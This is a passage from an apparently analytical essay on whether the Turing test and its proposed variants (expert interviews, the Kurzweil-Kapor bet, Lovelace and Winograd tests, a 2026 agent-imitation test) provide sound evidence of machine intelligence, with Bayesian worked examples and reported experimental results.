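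Quattrociocchi and colleagues conclude from such cases that similar behaviour alone is no evidence of whether the underlying processes support general intelligence. This conclusion goes too far, because they found the difference in confidence by examining behaviour in difficult cases. Their experiment is a better argument for harder tests than for abandoning behavioural evidence.

In *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues treat people and language models as two equally unknown black boxes. We do not fully understand how human minds produce behaviour, and our idea of intelligence comes from people. But people designed and built language models, and we know that they work by using statistics to predict the next piece of text. Vannacci thinks this is enough to explain what they do without supposing that they are intelligent. To establish machine intelligence,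 he would want evidence of behaviour that this mechanism cannot fully explain.

Vannacci is right that the two cases differ, but "predicting the next piece of text" describes a model's task and training more than the method it has learned. A network could predict the answers to sums by memorising them or by finding a general way to add, and his description fits both. His standard also seems impossible to meet, since a computer's mechanism always accounts for its output at some level. By the same reasoning, a complete account of the brain's cells would show that people are not intelligent. Leon Bergen told Johnson that researchers still lack a detailed account of how models' abilities emerged.

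A better version of the objection treats a system's origin as evidence. In another comment on Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin compares the problem to recognising fruit. A quick look is normally enough in a grocery shop, but it would not be if you knew that people had spent years making convincing fakes. He argues that it is likewise reasonable to draw different conclusions from the same answers depending on whether they come from a person or a machine.

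Models have far more memory, data and computing power than any person, and one commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) would expect a human with the same resources to do at least as well. A student who correctly answers questions in twenty subjects is probably intelligent, because no student could have memorised all the answers. A model trained on much of the internet may have seen many of them, so its correct answers are weaker evidence of intelligence unless the questions are new. The same score can therefore mean different things for a person and a model, though this does not show that models lack intelligence.

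### Does it matter what intelligence really is?

In *Has AI Succeeded?*, William Rapaport (2026) thinks what intelligence really is matters less than whether we take a system to be intelligent. He reads Turing as replacing the first question with the second. He compares the test's judge to one in a televised cooking contest, whose verdict depends on personal taste as well as on the dish.

Rapaport distinguishes two kinds of judge. Credulous judges have a friendly conversation and either cannot tell the machine from a person or do not try. Incredulous judges are experts who probe aggressively for what the machine lacks. He thinks language models have convinced the general public but not, on the whole, the experts. He also worries that people who think a model is intelligent will trust its answers, which are not yet reliable. That danger exists whether or not the model has passed a formal test.

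This is a good account of how people respond to chatbots, but it leaves little room for false positives. If all that matters is whether we take a system to be intelligent, someone who takes ELIZA to be intelligent is not mistaken. Yet Rapaport seems to think people can be wrong about this. He describes a user who pretended to be Hamlet and had an insight when ELIZA happened to repeat an earlier remark. Rapaport gives ELIZA no credit for the insight because he knows how the program works, which he could not have learned from the user's reaction alone.

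### How much a pass should change our minds

Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a belief in the light of new evidence, gives a way to weigh a pass. The odds that a system is intelligent after it passes are:

odds before the test × (chance that an intelligent system passes ÷ chance that an unintelligent system passes)

The part in brackets is called the likelihood ratio. If it is 1, both kinds of system pass equally often, so a pass is no evidence either way. The further it is above 1, the more strongly a pass suggests intelligence.

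Suppose, using invented numbers, that 200 of 1,000 AI systems are intelligent. Each system takes two tests, a five-minute chat with an untrained judge and a two-hour examination by experts.

| | Short casual test | Long expert test |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent systems that pass | 80% (160 of 200) | 60% (120 of 200) |
| Unintelligent systems that pass | 40% (320 of 800) | 2% (16 of 800) |
| Likelihood ratio | 2 | 30 |
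| Chance that a system is intelligent if it passes | 33% | 88% |

Before either test, a given system has a 20% chance of being intelligent. Passing the casual test raises that chance only to 33%, because 320 of the 480 systems that pass are unintelligent. Fewer intelligent systems pass the expert test, but passing it raises the chance to 88% because only 2% of unintelligent systems pass. If 10% of them did, passing would raise the chance to only 60%.

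The starting odds matter too. Someone who thought there was a 1% chance that a system was intelligent would raise that estimate to about 2% if it passed the casual test and 23% if it passed the expert one. This explains part of the disagreement between Chen and colleagues and their critics, who could accept the same results and still reach different conclusions. Anyone who is certain that Searle is right starts at 0%, and no test result would change their mind about whether a program understands.

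Repeated passes of the casual test may not be independent evidence of intelligence. Suppose 40% of the unintelligent systems pass because they are good at small talk. The same systems would probably pass again with similar judges, so further passes would add very little. If the passes were independent, ten of them would multiply the odds of intelligence by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000. More games reduce the role of luck, but they do not expose a trick that works on most judges. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore gives most weight to success in many long games against a variety of skilled participants.

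The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate to 73%, which makes a pass harder to interpret. Johnson cites the 73% without mentioning the prompt. The prompt did not change the model's parameters, so it presumably did not double the model's intelligence. A win rate therefore does not measure a system's intelligence, and the 73% should be compared with how often unintelligent systems would win with an equally good persona.

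Nobody knows that figure. If a persona helps unintelligent systems proportionally more, the likelihood ratio falls. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it raises the pass rate of intelligent systems from 40% to 80% and that of unintelligent ones from 10% to 40%. The ratio falls from 4 to 2, and a pass raises the chance of intelligence from 20% to 33% instead of 50%. But if playing a character well takes intelligence, the persona might help unintelligent systems very little. If their pass rate rose only from 10% to 15%, the ratio would rise above 5.

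The first possibility seems more likely in a short casual test. A shy young person who writes in slang can give brief, vague answers without arousing suspicion, much as rambling humans would make it easier for Block's hybrid machine to pass. Jones and Bergen had also picked this prompt as the most convincing of those they tried. The persona result is therefore a reason to give less weight to passing a five-minute test, but not to dismiss it.

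To put numbers into the formula, researchers would need to test systems that they already knew to be unintelligent. ELIZA is one such system. Judges in San Diego mistook it for a human often enough to make a single verdict of "human" weak evidence, though it fell far short of passing overall. A fluent modern system that everyone agreed lacked intelligence would be a better comparison, but there is no such agreement. Conversation alone cannot produce it, because people disagree about what a good conversation proves. Evidence from inside the models might help, and *Agentic Large Language Models* recommends using it alongside tests of behaviour, partly because small changes to a task can make a model's humanlike behaviour break down.

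## Can the test miss intelligence that is there?

An intelligent machine can fail the Turing test because the judge is looking for a human rather than for intelligence. The machine may lack associations that people pick up by living a human life, or it may answer too well to seem human. Even a machine that passes can have abilities that its score doesn't reflect. This matters for emergent intelligence because the concepts that form in a machine during training need not resemble ours.

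### A test for seagulls

In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), the psychologist Robert French agreed with Turing that any machine able to pass would be intelligent. But he argued that only something that had experienced the world as people do could pass, and that this made the test nearly useless in practice.

He illustrated this with a parable. On a Nordic island, the only flying animals anyone knows are seagulls. Two philosophers there try to define flight but fail, because a thrown pebble moves through the air, a balloon stays up, and a penguin has wings and feathers, yet none of these counts as flying. They decide instead to watch a real seagull and a candidate machine on two radar screens, and to certify the machine as flying only if they can never tell the two apart. Pebbles and soap bubbles fail this test, as they should, but so do helicopters, jets, bats and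 hummingbirds. The test detects only flight that looks like a seagull's, and perhaps only like that of seagulls from their own island.

French thought a well-prepared interrogator could use the same method to expose any machine. The day before the game, she puts a list of questions to people from the same culture and averages their answers. She then gives the list to both players and decides that the one whose answers are closer to the averages is the human. Her questions are "subcognitive", meaning that the answers depend on unconscious associations. For example, she might ask how plausible "Flugly" is, from 0 to 10, as a child's name for a teddy bear. French expected people to find it rather cute, because it brings to mind "snugly" and "cuddly", and even "ugly" suggests the Ugly Duckling, but he thought it would be a hopeless surname for a glamorous film star. Another question asks people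 to rate dry leaves as hiding places. French suggested about 4, because children hide in piles of autumn leaves, though no definition of a leaf mentions this.

French argued that banning such questions would not help. Any question that tests analogy or categorisation draws on the same associations, and without those questions the interrogator could ask about little beyond simple facts, such as the capital of France. He also imagined a being exactly like us except that its eyes were on its knees. Cycling, crawling and walking down a crowded hallway would be so different for it that its associations would reveal it wasn't human, even though the position of its eyes would not make it less intelligent.

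Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, agreed that the test was too demanding but showed that a computer without a body could answer some of French's questions. To rate "Flugly", his program counted web pages on which a word beginning with "Flu" appeared close to a word for each role. Such words appeared on 1 of 12,216 pages about glamorous actresses, 4 of 21,682 about accountants and movies, and 421 of 508,833 about teddy bears. Converted to a scale from 1 to 10, these proportions gave ratings of 1 for the actress, 2 for an accountant in a film and 10 for the bear, the same order as French's.

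The demonstration was rough. Turney's scale always gave the lowest result a 1 and the highest a 10, and the only page about an actress matched because of the word "Fluid" in a milk advertisement. The program found no evidence for the smell of a wet bath towel, so it defaulted to 5. Turney checked the answers only with an informal survey. But he was right that human writing contains many of the associations that French thought a machine could get only through lived experience.

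Language models learn from far more text, and the San Diego judges did worst when they asked about human experiences, where French would have expected them to do well. However, none of those judges had polled people beforehand. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, people could barely tell a model's word associations from a human's, but a trained classifier did better. Machines' associations may therefore differ from ours, as French argued, but in ways an interrogator would notice less easily than he expected.

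Language models also have an advantage in the test because they learn from human writing. A system that developed its general concepts from something else could fail the test every time and still meet Krakauer and colleagues' definition of emergent intelligence, which does not require concepts that people share.

### Aeroplanes with beaks

*Turing Test Considered Harmful* (Hayes and Ford, 1995) uses flight to argue that imitating people was the wrong goal for AI. For centuries, people trying to build flying machines copied birds. This made sense while nobody knew how birds flew, since feathers, flapping or even the beak might have been essential. Progress came when engineers stopped copying. The Wright brothers treated lift, power-to-weight ratio and control as separate problems and used whatever worked, including box kites and launch catapults. Experiments with artificial flyers also led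 to the airfoil, the wing shape that produces lift, and only then could people recognise it in a gull's wing. Aircraft now fly much faster than any bird, but they cannot land on a branch and would fail a Turing test for flight.

Hayes and Ford thought the test led researchers to disown their successes. A machine with the mind of a dog would be a real achievement, yet it would never win an imitation game. Critics called specialised programs "idiot savants" for doing only the job they were built for, a complaint nobody makes about other machines. Hayes and Ford also argued that a program that was like a human would be almost useless, because the world already has plenty of humans.

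One part of this case is weaker now, because developers made today's most general AI systems by training networks to predict human writing, which is a form of imitation, although winning Turing's game was not the purpose. The comparison with flight is also weak, because anyone can see that an aeroplane flies without knowing aerodynamics, but intelligence has no such obvious sign. Turing therefore relied on humans as the one agreed example, much as the islanders relied on seagulls. French concluded that the field might need a theory of intelligence more than a test for it. Still, Hayes and Ford were right in their central point that a machine can differ from a person without being less intelligent.

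### Abilities that do not show in the score

To pass the Turing test, a machine that is faster or more accurate than people has to hide it. The machine in Turing's sample dialogue takes half a minute to do a sum. Hayes and Ford compared such disguises to gluing a beak and feathers onto an aeroplane. They described a winner of the Loebner competition, an annual contest for chatbots, that sometimes mistyped a word and then corrected it at human typing speed.

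*Normality and the Turing Test* (Kabbach, 2025) argues that the test targets average human intelligence, so a machine must make the mistakes that ordinary people make. Kabbach thought language models were unlikely to pass because their users want correct answers, but accepted that developers could train them to make suitable mistakes. This forecast was too pessimistic, since a persona prompt was enough for a model to pass in the San Diego experiment. Kabbach's explanation still fits that experiment, in which ignorance was one of the more reliable signs of a human.

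The Conversation's *AI is closer than ever to passing the Turing test for intelligence* points out that developers often design chatbots to say straight away that they are not human, so these chatbots fail the test however able they are.

Judges also cannot give credit for ability that they do not recognise. A judge who cannot follow advanced mathematics will treat a machine that gives a correct proof the same as one that gives fluent nonsense. People can sometimes check answers they could not have produced, as when they confirm the factors of a large number by multiplying them. But in the imitation game, an impressive answer may count against the player who gives it. Hayes and Ford report that some Loebner judges took a woman for a machine because she wrote long, well-composed and informative paragraphs.

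The score also stops rising as the machine improves once judges can no longer find clues. Suppose the judge finds a clue that correctly identifies the machine in a proportion *d* of three-party games and guesses in the rest. The machine wins half of the guessed games, so its win rate is (1 − *d*)/2.

| Machine | Games in which a clue gives it away | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 80% | 10% |
| Better | 40% | 30% |
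| Good enough to leave no clues | 0% | 50% |
| Far more able, and also leaves no clues | 0% | 50% |

A machine's win rate can exceed 50%, as GPT-4.5's did, if judges misread the clues. This means the machine matched the judges' idea of a human better than the human players did, not that it had reached a higher level of intelligence.

The 15-minute games in San Diego may show this ceiling. GPT-5 won 59% of its games and LLaMa-3.1-405B won 56%, although GPT-5 is much more capable. If each of the three machines in that experiment played a third of the games, the standard error of the difference would be about 6 percentage points, so the 3-point difference does not show that judges could tell which model was better. Low scores can also hide differences in ability. In the shorter games, GPT-4o without a persona did no better than ELIZA, a much less capable program.

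French complained that the test allows no degrees of intelligence, although we readily rank dogs above sparrows and sparrows above spiders. *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley* also criticises the test as all or nothing. Win rates partly answer this complaint because they vary. But they measure how easily judges spot a machine, which may change very little as the machine becomes more intelligent.

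### Two opposite biases

People can make two opposite mistakes when they compare machines with themselves. One is anthropomorphism, seeing human qualities in a machine without enough evidence. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes the other, holding machines to human standards without good reason and dismissing abilities that differ from ours.

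Millière and Rathkopf distinguish competence, what a system could do under ideal conditions, from performance, what it does on a given occasion. A student might do well on an exam by cheating, or know the material but panic and do badly. Psychologists allow for both possibilities in people. Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers nearly always question language models' successes but take their failures at face value.

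One form of the bias is overlooking that a model may have failed because of some other demand of the task. Suppose researchers want to know whether a model has learned that "every child has studied" is grammatical and "every child have studied" is not. They can ask the model which is better, or compare the probabilities it assigns to the two sentences. The second method often gives better results, because a model can follow a rule of grammar without being good at answering questions about it. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives a similar example from tests of whether a model can track a person's false belief.

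A test can also miss intelligence when it compares people and machines under unequal conditions. In one study, people beat language models on sentences with several clauses nested inside one another, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

It is easy to overuse the defence that a model failed because the test made some extra demand. Models did well on puzzles that involved continuing a pattern of letters, then did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Critics concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Defenders replied that the new puzzles required counting, which the models did badly without extra tools. Almost any failure could be excused this way, so defenders need to show that performance recovers when the extra demand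 is removed.

Millière and Rathkopf count a demand as a distraction from the ability being tested if it lowers performance and is conceptually separate from that ability. Pretending to be human seems to be such a distraction in a test of intelligence. It is not part of what most people mean by intelligence, and GPT-4.5's win rate doubled when it was given a character to play, which left it with less of the pretence to invent.

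Millière and Rathkopf call the other form of the bias mechanistic chauvinism. It means taking any difference from the human method as proof that an ability is not real. In their example, a network that learns a general way to add is competent at addition even if no person adds that way. Its competence depends on how widely the method works, as in Krakauer and colleagues' definition of emergent intelligence.

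The neurobiologist Giorgio Gilestro, in *The Mimicry Trap* (2026), argues that people have long denied intelligence to beings they considered unlikely to have it. When such a being shows an ability they firmly believe it cannot have, they reclassify the evidence as imitation, instinct or training. In 1772, Boston printers refused to publish the poems of Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman, because they did not believe that she had written them. Eighteen prominent Bostonians questioned her and signed a statement that the poems were hers. Thomas Jefferson still denied that she was a poet. Gilestro stresses that the comparison with AI concerns only the form of the reasoning, not the wrong done to her.

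In another case from Gilestro's own field, bumblebees learned to roll a ball to a target for sugar by watching another bee do it. When tested alone, they rolled the closest ball instead of the more distant one they had seen moved, so they were not simply copying. Gilestro says sceptics have still tended to explain away such findings as reflexes.

To separate reasonable doubt from prejudice, Gilestro asks sceptics to say in advance what evidence would change their minds. Researchers must be able to test for this evidence, and it must also count as evidence of intelligence in a person or an animal. Vannacci's demand for behaviour that a model's mechanism cannot explain would probably fail this requirement. Some doubts about AI are still reasonable, despite the historical comparison. A model may have seen the answers during training, and Gilestro accepts that a particular objection of this kind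 can be sound. Enthusiasts should likewise say in advance which failures would lower their estimate of a model.

Turing's game gives some protection against this prejudice, because a judge who does not know which player is the machine cannot dismiss its answers just because they come from a machine. But the screen hides only the machine's physical form, so an unfamiliar way of talking or thinking can still count against it.

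### The 75th anniversary

A meeting at the Royal Society in London on 2 October 2025 marked the 75th anniversary of Turing's paper. Those present agreed that it was time to retire the test, according to Communications of the ACM's *Why It’s Time to Sunset the Turing Test*. The science writer Philip Ball also reports a nearly unanimous verdict in *Was the Turing Test always meaningless?*

Most of the reported criticism concerned false positives. The computer scientist Wendy Hall said Turing had overestimated human intelligence, because people are so easy to fool. Alan Kay, another computer scientist, recalled that ELIZA had shocked its creator by deceiving people after very short conversations, and said that Turing's paper should have had a short half-life. Sarah Dillon, a Cambridge professor, argued that passing the test proves only that a machine can imitate some human intellectual operations.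 Ball quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus as saying that "Imitation is not the essence of intelligence". If he is right, the test could also produce false negatives, because a machine could be intelligent without being good at imitation.

Speakers at a conference in Cambridge that month focused more on what human-likeness leaves out, according to *Imitation and Intelligence* (Forward, 2025). The psychologist Alison Gopnik argued that there is no single general intelligence, only trade-offs between abilities. In her view, current AI is good at pursuing a set goal but lacks the curiosity and play through which children learn about causes. Tom Griffiths of Princeton suggested that human limitations may now be the best way to tell people from machines. For example, people find it harder to name the colour of a word's letters than to read the word, and companies are already trying to use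 such quirks to identify humans online. A machine could fail a check like this because it did the task better than a person would.

The two complaints call for different remedies. If judges are too easy to fool, experimenters can use experts and give them more time. But better judges would also fail more machines that are intelligent but unlike us, as French's interrogator would. An August 2026 article in *Science* rejects judging progress by whether a system can imitate, match or replace a human, according to *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) from CHIA, an AI research centre at Cambridge.

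### What Turing claimed for the test

Turing conceded that a machine might think quite differently from a person. He offered passing the test as sufficient for intelligence, not necessary, so an intelligent machine that fails does not contradict him. Kabbach compares passing the test to speaking English, which shows that someone has the capacity for language but is not necessary for having it.

This reply protects Turing's claim, but it also means that failing the test may be almost no evidence that a system lacks intelligence. Suppose again that 200 of 1,000 systems are intelligent, but that few of those 200 talk like people. With invented pass rates of 10% for the intelligent systems and 2% for the others, 36 systems pass, of which 20, or 56%, are intelligent. The test misses the other 180 intelligent systems, which make up 19% of the 964 that fail. Any one system had a 20% chance of being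 intelligent before the test, so failing barely changes that estimate.

Gonçalves, in the defence of Turing published in November 2025, goes further and argues that Turing meant the game as a thought experiment to show what digital computers could do, rather than as a practical benchmark. In his account, Turing described several versions to answer different critics, not out of carelessness about experimental design. Turing had been happy to use chess as a first test of machine intelligence, and he focused on human conversation as a concession to the critics Geoffrey Jefferson and Michael Polanyi, who dismissed chess as too rule-bound and insisted on language. Gonçalves adds that AI pioneers such as John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky took the proposal as a definition of the field's problem and never planned to run it. Practical contests became prominent only in the 1990s, with the Loebner Prize,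 which Minsky called "stupid".

Gonçalves also answers Hall's charge that Turing overestimated people. In 1948, Turing noted that playing chess against a machine could feel like a contest with "something alive", so he knew how readily people see a mind in a machine.

The claim that Turing had no real experiment in mind is harder to accept. He wrote that the only satisfactory support for his view would come from "waiting for the end of the century and then doing the experiment described". Gonçalves takes this to mean building a machine that could learn to answer unrestricted questions as a person would, but Turing had also described how to question the machine. If Gonçalves is right, Hayes and Ford's objections apply more to the Loebner Prize and the modern experiments than to Turing. The objections are still just as strong, because researchers now run the game and report the scores.

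## Can the imitation test be repaired?

Most proposed repairs to the Turing test fix one fault and leave another. Longer interviews make it harder for an unintelligent machine to pass, but they also give judges more time to notice that an intelligent machine isn't human. Other versions change the task, the judge or the standard of comparison. In a 2026 version, AI models imitate each other instead of people. Its scores roughly match the models' rankings on ordinary benchmarks, although some of its verdicts depend heavily on style.

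### Longer interviews and the bet for 2029

In 2002, the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. According to their *Bet 1* (2002), $20,000 will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins, or to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

The rules, which Kurzweil (2002) sets out in *A wager on the Turing test*, are much stricter than those of most experiments. A committee with one member for each side and one neutral member chooses three judges and three human players whom the judges do not know. Each judge interviews the computer and the three people by text for two hours each, so a single trial takes 24 hours of interviews. All the players may invent life stories. To pass, the computer must meet two conditions:

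- At least two of the three judges must call it human.
- Each judge ranks the four players from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer's median rank must be at least as high as that of two of the three people. For example, a median of 3 would be enough against people with medians of 4, 2 and 2.

Two hours of questioning would make it hard to pass with short, vague answers. The ranking also helps when judges are too trusting, because even a judge who calls everyone human must say who seems least human.

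But three judges are very few. Suppose each has a 20% chance of mistaking the computer for a person, independently of the others. The chance that at least two are fooled is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or about 10%. The rules require at least three trials but don't specify how many the computer must pass. If one were enough, the computer would have about a 28% chance of meeting the first condition at least once in three trials. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests asking judges for probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts, which would give more information per interview.

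The bet is still open. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kurzweil did not claim victory when Eugene Goostman's promoters announced a pass in 2014, and that he expected a long period of dubious claims. The five-minute games in San Diego do not meet the bet's terms either. The combined forecast of the 525 people who have answered Barnett's *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) on the forecasting site Metaculus gives Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning.

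A win would be strong evidence of intelligence, but a loss would be only weak evidence against it, because two hours is plenty of time to ask questions like French's.

### Adding a body

A text-only test cannot show whether a machine can connect words with the things they refer to. Stevan Harnad's "total Turing test" therefore requires a robot that can sense and move roughly as people do and respond to everything they respond to. Harnad did not require the robot to match a brain molecule by molecule. He thought that anyone who could build it would have solved every problem in modelling the mind.

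The Stanford Encyclopedia questions whether the total test adds much, since Harnad thought a machine would probably need a robot's abilities to converse well. Language models have weakened this objection by passing text tests without a body, so the total test would now demand something extra. That doesn't make it a better test of intelligence. *Intelligence is not deception* (Pantsar, 2025) calls it needlessly limiting because only a robot that can move by itself could pass. A machine that reasoned extremely well but couldn't move would fail. Zhang and colleagues' tasks with images covered only a small part of what Harnad wanted.

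Paul Schweizer's "truly total" version of the test would also require machines as a group to have a record of achievement like humanity's, including languages, scientific works and symphonies, before we could call any one machine intelligent based on its behaviour. This would protect against a machine that only repeats what people have done, but it could not identify the first intelligent machine.

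### Letting the machine judge

Stuart Watt's inverted Turing test, from 1996, makes the machine the judge. The machine passes if it tells people from machines about as well as a human judge would, and makes similar mistakes. It no longer has to lie or hide its abilities. Watt thought recognising other minds was an important part of intelligence.

*GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024) describes an experiment along these lines. AI models and a separate group of people read transcripts of earlier Turing tests and decided whether each player was a human or a machine. Both groups labelled GPT-4 human more often than they labelled real people human. By Watt's standard, sharing this human error counts in the models' favour. However, the models read other people's interviews rather than choosing their own questions.

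The inverted test can still produce both false positives and false negatives. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, simple classifiers detected AI-written captions much better than people did, so a program can judge well without general intelligence. A highly intelligent machine that made none of the usual human mistakes would fail the test.

### Creating something new

The Lovelace test takes its name from Ada Lovelace, the nineteenth-century mathematician who doubted that machines could originate anything. Selmer Bringsjord and two colleagues proposed it in 2001 because they thought a machine could pass the Turing test by blindly following its designers' rules. A machine passes their test if:

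1. It produces something, such as a story or a picture.
2. It does so by a process it can repeat, and not through a hardware fault.
3. Its designers, or anyone with their knowledge and resources, cannot explain how it did so.

This repair comes closest to testing for abilities that nobody designed in. But the Stanford Encyclopedia points out that the third condition depends on what counts as an explanation. If the explanation must be complete, complicated programs pass too easily, because nobody can explain every detail of a long program's output, such as why it gave 3.16 instead of 3.17. If a rough outline is enough, even people might fail, because we can say in outline that they take in information, process it and respond. Neural networks make the first problem worse, because their developers cannot trace most outputs through billions of parameters. Even a dull sentence from a chatbot might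 therefore count as creative.

Mark Riedl's 2014 version replaces the third condition with a task. A judge chooses a type of work, sets requirements for it, and decides whether the machine has met them. A referee checks that an average person could reasonably be expected to meet them too.

Gajewska (2025), in *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence*, ran a related experiment on art made by DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator. The judges were 46 master's students in Poland with a background in cognitive science or computer science. They identified the AI image 75.2% of the time when they saw it alongside a human one, but only 46.4% of their verdicts were right when they saw one image at a time. Just 22% recognised that AI had made a picture of a melancholy puppy in a diner. The students liked the two kinds of art about equally, with average ratings of 3.3 out of 5 for AI images and 3.2 for human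 ones, but they rated only two of each.

The choice of images affected these results. Gajewska took the DALL-E 2 images from OpenAI's social media posts, which presumably showed the system at its best. The pair that students found easiest (93.5% correct) consisted of Gustav Klimt's famous painting *The Kiss* and DALL-E 2's variation on it, so some students may have recognised the original. Nobody set requirements for the images or tried to explain how the system had made them. The experiment therefore tested whether AI art can pass for human art, which is closer to Turing's test than to either version of the Lovelace test.

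### Questions that need common sense

Winograd schemas remove both the judge and the pretence. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed them in 2011 as pairs of nearly identical sentences, such as:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too small.

The machine must say what "it" refers to, which is the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. People find this easy because they know how containers work. A program that always chose the first noun would get only one right.

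The first system to beat chance on the original 285 examples of the Winograd Schema Challenge scored 57.1% in 2018, according to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023). A year later, the language model RoBERTa scored 90.1%, close to human accuracy. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that several systems had passed 90% by then. Developers had trained these models further on problems of the same kind.

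*Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* argues that systems could exploit weaknesses in the questions without having the intelligence the test was meant to detect. A high score could reflect common sense, practice with similar sentences or some of both. Asking a machine to explain its answers might help distinguish these, but would make the test harder to write and mark. The schemas removed the problem of gullible judges, but systems could still be trained for them, as for other benchmarks.

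### Counting the energy

*Can machines think efficiently?* (Winchell, 2025) proposes keeping the imitation game but showing the judge how much energy each player used to answer each question. Two players can reach the same answer through very different processes, and the energy readings would give the judge some evidence of the difference. The game would need a device that measures the energy use of brains and computers in the same units. Winchell calls this device a "psychoergometer", admits that it does not exist, and suggests measuring only part of the energy instead.

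Even a perfect device would partly measure the hardware, because moving a model to a more efficient chip would improve its reading without changing its answers. The reading might also immediately reveal which participant was the machine, however intelligent it was.

### Imitating something other than a human

*Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues, 2026) drops the human as the fixed standard, just as French's islanders should have dropped the seagull as their standard for flight. In its version of the test, any agent, meaning any system that exchanges messages, can imitate any other. Toby Walsh's earlier Meta-Turing Test let machines be judges, but the players still imitated humans.

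The test of agent *A* against agent *B* works as follows:

1. One copy of *B* acts as the judge and talks to an unknown partner.
2. Half the time, the partner is another copy of *B*. Otherwise, it is *A* with instructions to imitate *B*.
3. The judge answers 1 if it thinks the partner is *B*, and 0 if not.

Let *p*(*A*, *B*) be the probability that the judge is right. Guessing would give ½. *A* passes against *B*, written *A* ≥ *B*, if

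*p*(*A*, *B*) ≤ ½ + *ε*

where *ε* is a small margin chosen in advance. In words, *A* passes if *B* can hardly do better than guess whether it is talking to itself or to *A*.

In the experiment, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised another copy of itself in 39 of 40 games but caught GPT-5.4 in none of 40. Each kind of game counts for half, so *p* = ½ × 39/40 + ½ × 0/40 = 0.49, and GPT-5.4 passes even with no margin. Claude Opus caught Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22 of 40 games, which gives *p* = ½ × 39/40 + ½ × 22/40 = 0.76. Gemini would pass only with a margin of more than 0.26.

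The definition has a loophole. If every copy of *B* knows a secret password and asks its partner for it, *A* will fail without the password, however intelligent it is. Mitropolsky and colleagues therefore add a version in which *A* can question a copy of *B* beforehand and learn the password. The questioning must end before the game starts, because otherwise *A* could pass the judge's questions to *B* and copy the answers.

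*A* ≥ *B* can be read as "*A* is at least as intelligent as *B*" only if *A* ≥ *C* holds whenever *A* ≥ *B* and *B* ≥ *C*. Mitropolsky and colleagues prove this rule only under strong conditions, which they do not claim today's models meet. The rule can fail because the judge changes from *B* to *C*, and *C* may ask *A* questions that *B* never thought of. In their experiment, the rule held just under 60% of the time with no margin.

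The researchers tested nine language models in 2,160 games. The results did not form a neat order, so the researchers gave each model a Turing score, the average of how often it fooled other models and how often it judged correctly. The last column ranks the models by a widely used index of benchmark results from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

| Model | Turing score | Fooled other models | Correct as a judge | Benchmark rank |
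|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.9% | 72.7% | 81.0% | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.7% | 72.1% | 77.2% | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9% | 90.7% | 55.0% | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.8% | 73.5% | 68.0% | 4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 65.6% | 74.5% | 56.8% | 6 |
| Grok 4.20 | 57.1% | 56.5% | 57.8% | 5 |
| Mistral Large | 47.1% | 49.5% | 44.8% | 7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 45.4% | 39.5% | 51.3% | 8 |
| Ministral 8B | 44.5% | 38.0% | 51.0% | 9 |

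The two orders differ only in two swapped pairs of neighbours, which is striking for a test with no fixed questions. The test also avoids the ceiling in the ordinary Turing test, because a more able model can be a harder judge as well as a better imitator. Extra time helped good judges. Claude Opus's accuracy when Gemini imitated it rose from 40% with one question to 90% with three or more, although these trials were small.

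But a pass can also reflect a poor judge. GPT-5.4 correctly identified Gemini as an impostor in 36 of 38 games but recognised its own copies in only 7 of 39, because it called almost every partner an impostor. Its overall accuracy in this pairing was therefore only 56%, so Gemini would pass with a margin of 0.1.

Style mattered as well. The judges asked about science, mathematics, logic or facts in about 63% of conversations, far more often than people do, but they asked about style or identity in 89%. When Mitropolsky and colleagues told the judges to ignore style and identity, most of the results they checked changed little, but Claude Opus became much worse at catching impostors. Its success fell from 22 of 40 games to 1 of 25 against Gemini, and from 24 of 25 to 7 of 25 against Qwen3 32B, a much weaker model. Encouraging harder questions raised its success against Qwen3 32B to 15 of 25.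 Claude Opus had evidently been recognising many impostors by their style, and without that clue it missed a large difference in ability.

Practice before the game had mixed effects. After Gemini questioned a copy of Claude Opus, its imitation of Opus was almost undetectable, but Ministral 8B became worse at imitating Qwen3 32B after practicing. When Mitropolsky and colleagues examined cases where practice hurt, they found that the imitator sometimes produced a caricature.

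Mitropolsky and colleagues accept that agreement with benchmarks doesn't prove that their test measures general intelligence. The nine models were all trained on human writing and may have been trained on one another's output, so the results may not carry over to a system with very different origins. The test would at least not require such a system to seem human. The system could act as the judge and show which other agents failed to imitate it, but they might fail because it used a secret password or had an odd manner, not because it was more intelligent.

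### A community instead of a game

The philosopher Pantsar thinks the main fault of the Turing test is its reliance on deception. Some birds pretend to be injured to draw predators away, but scientists usually explain this as instinct, not intelligence. An intelligent machine may also be bad at pretending. Pantsar also objects to the chatbot Eugene Goostman posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, because this gave judges an excuse for its strange answers.

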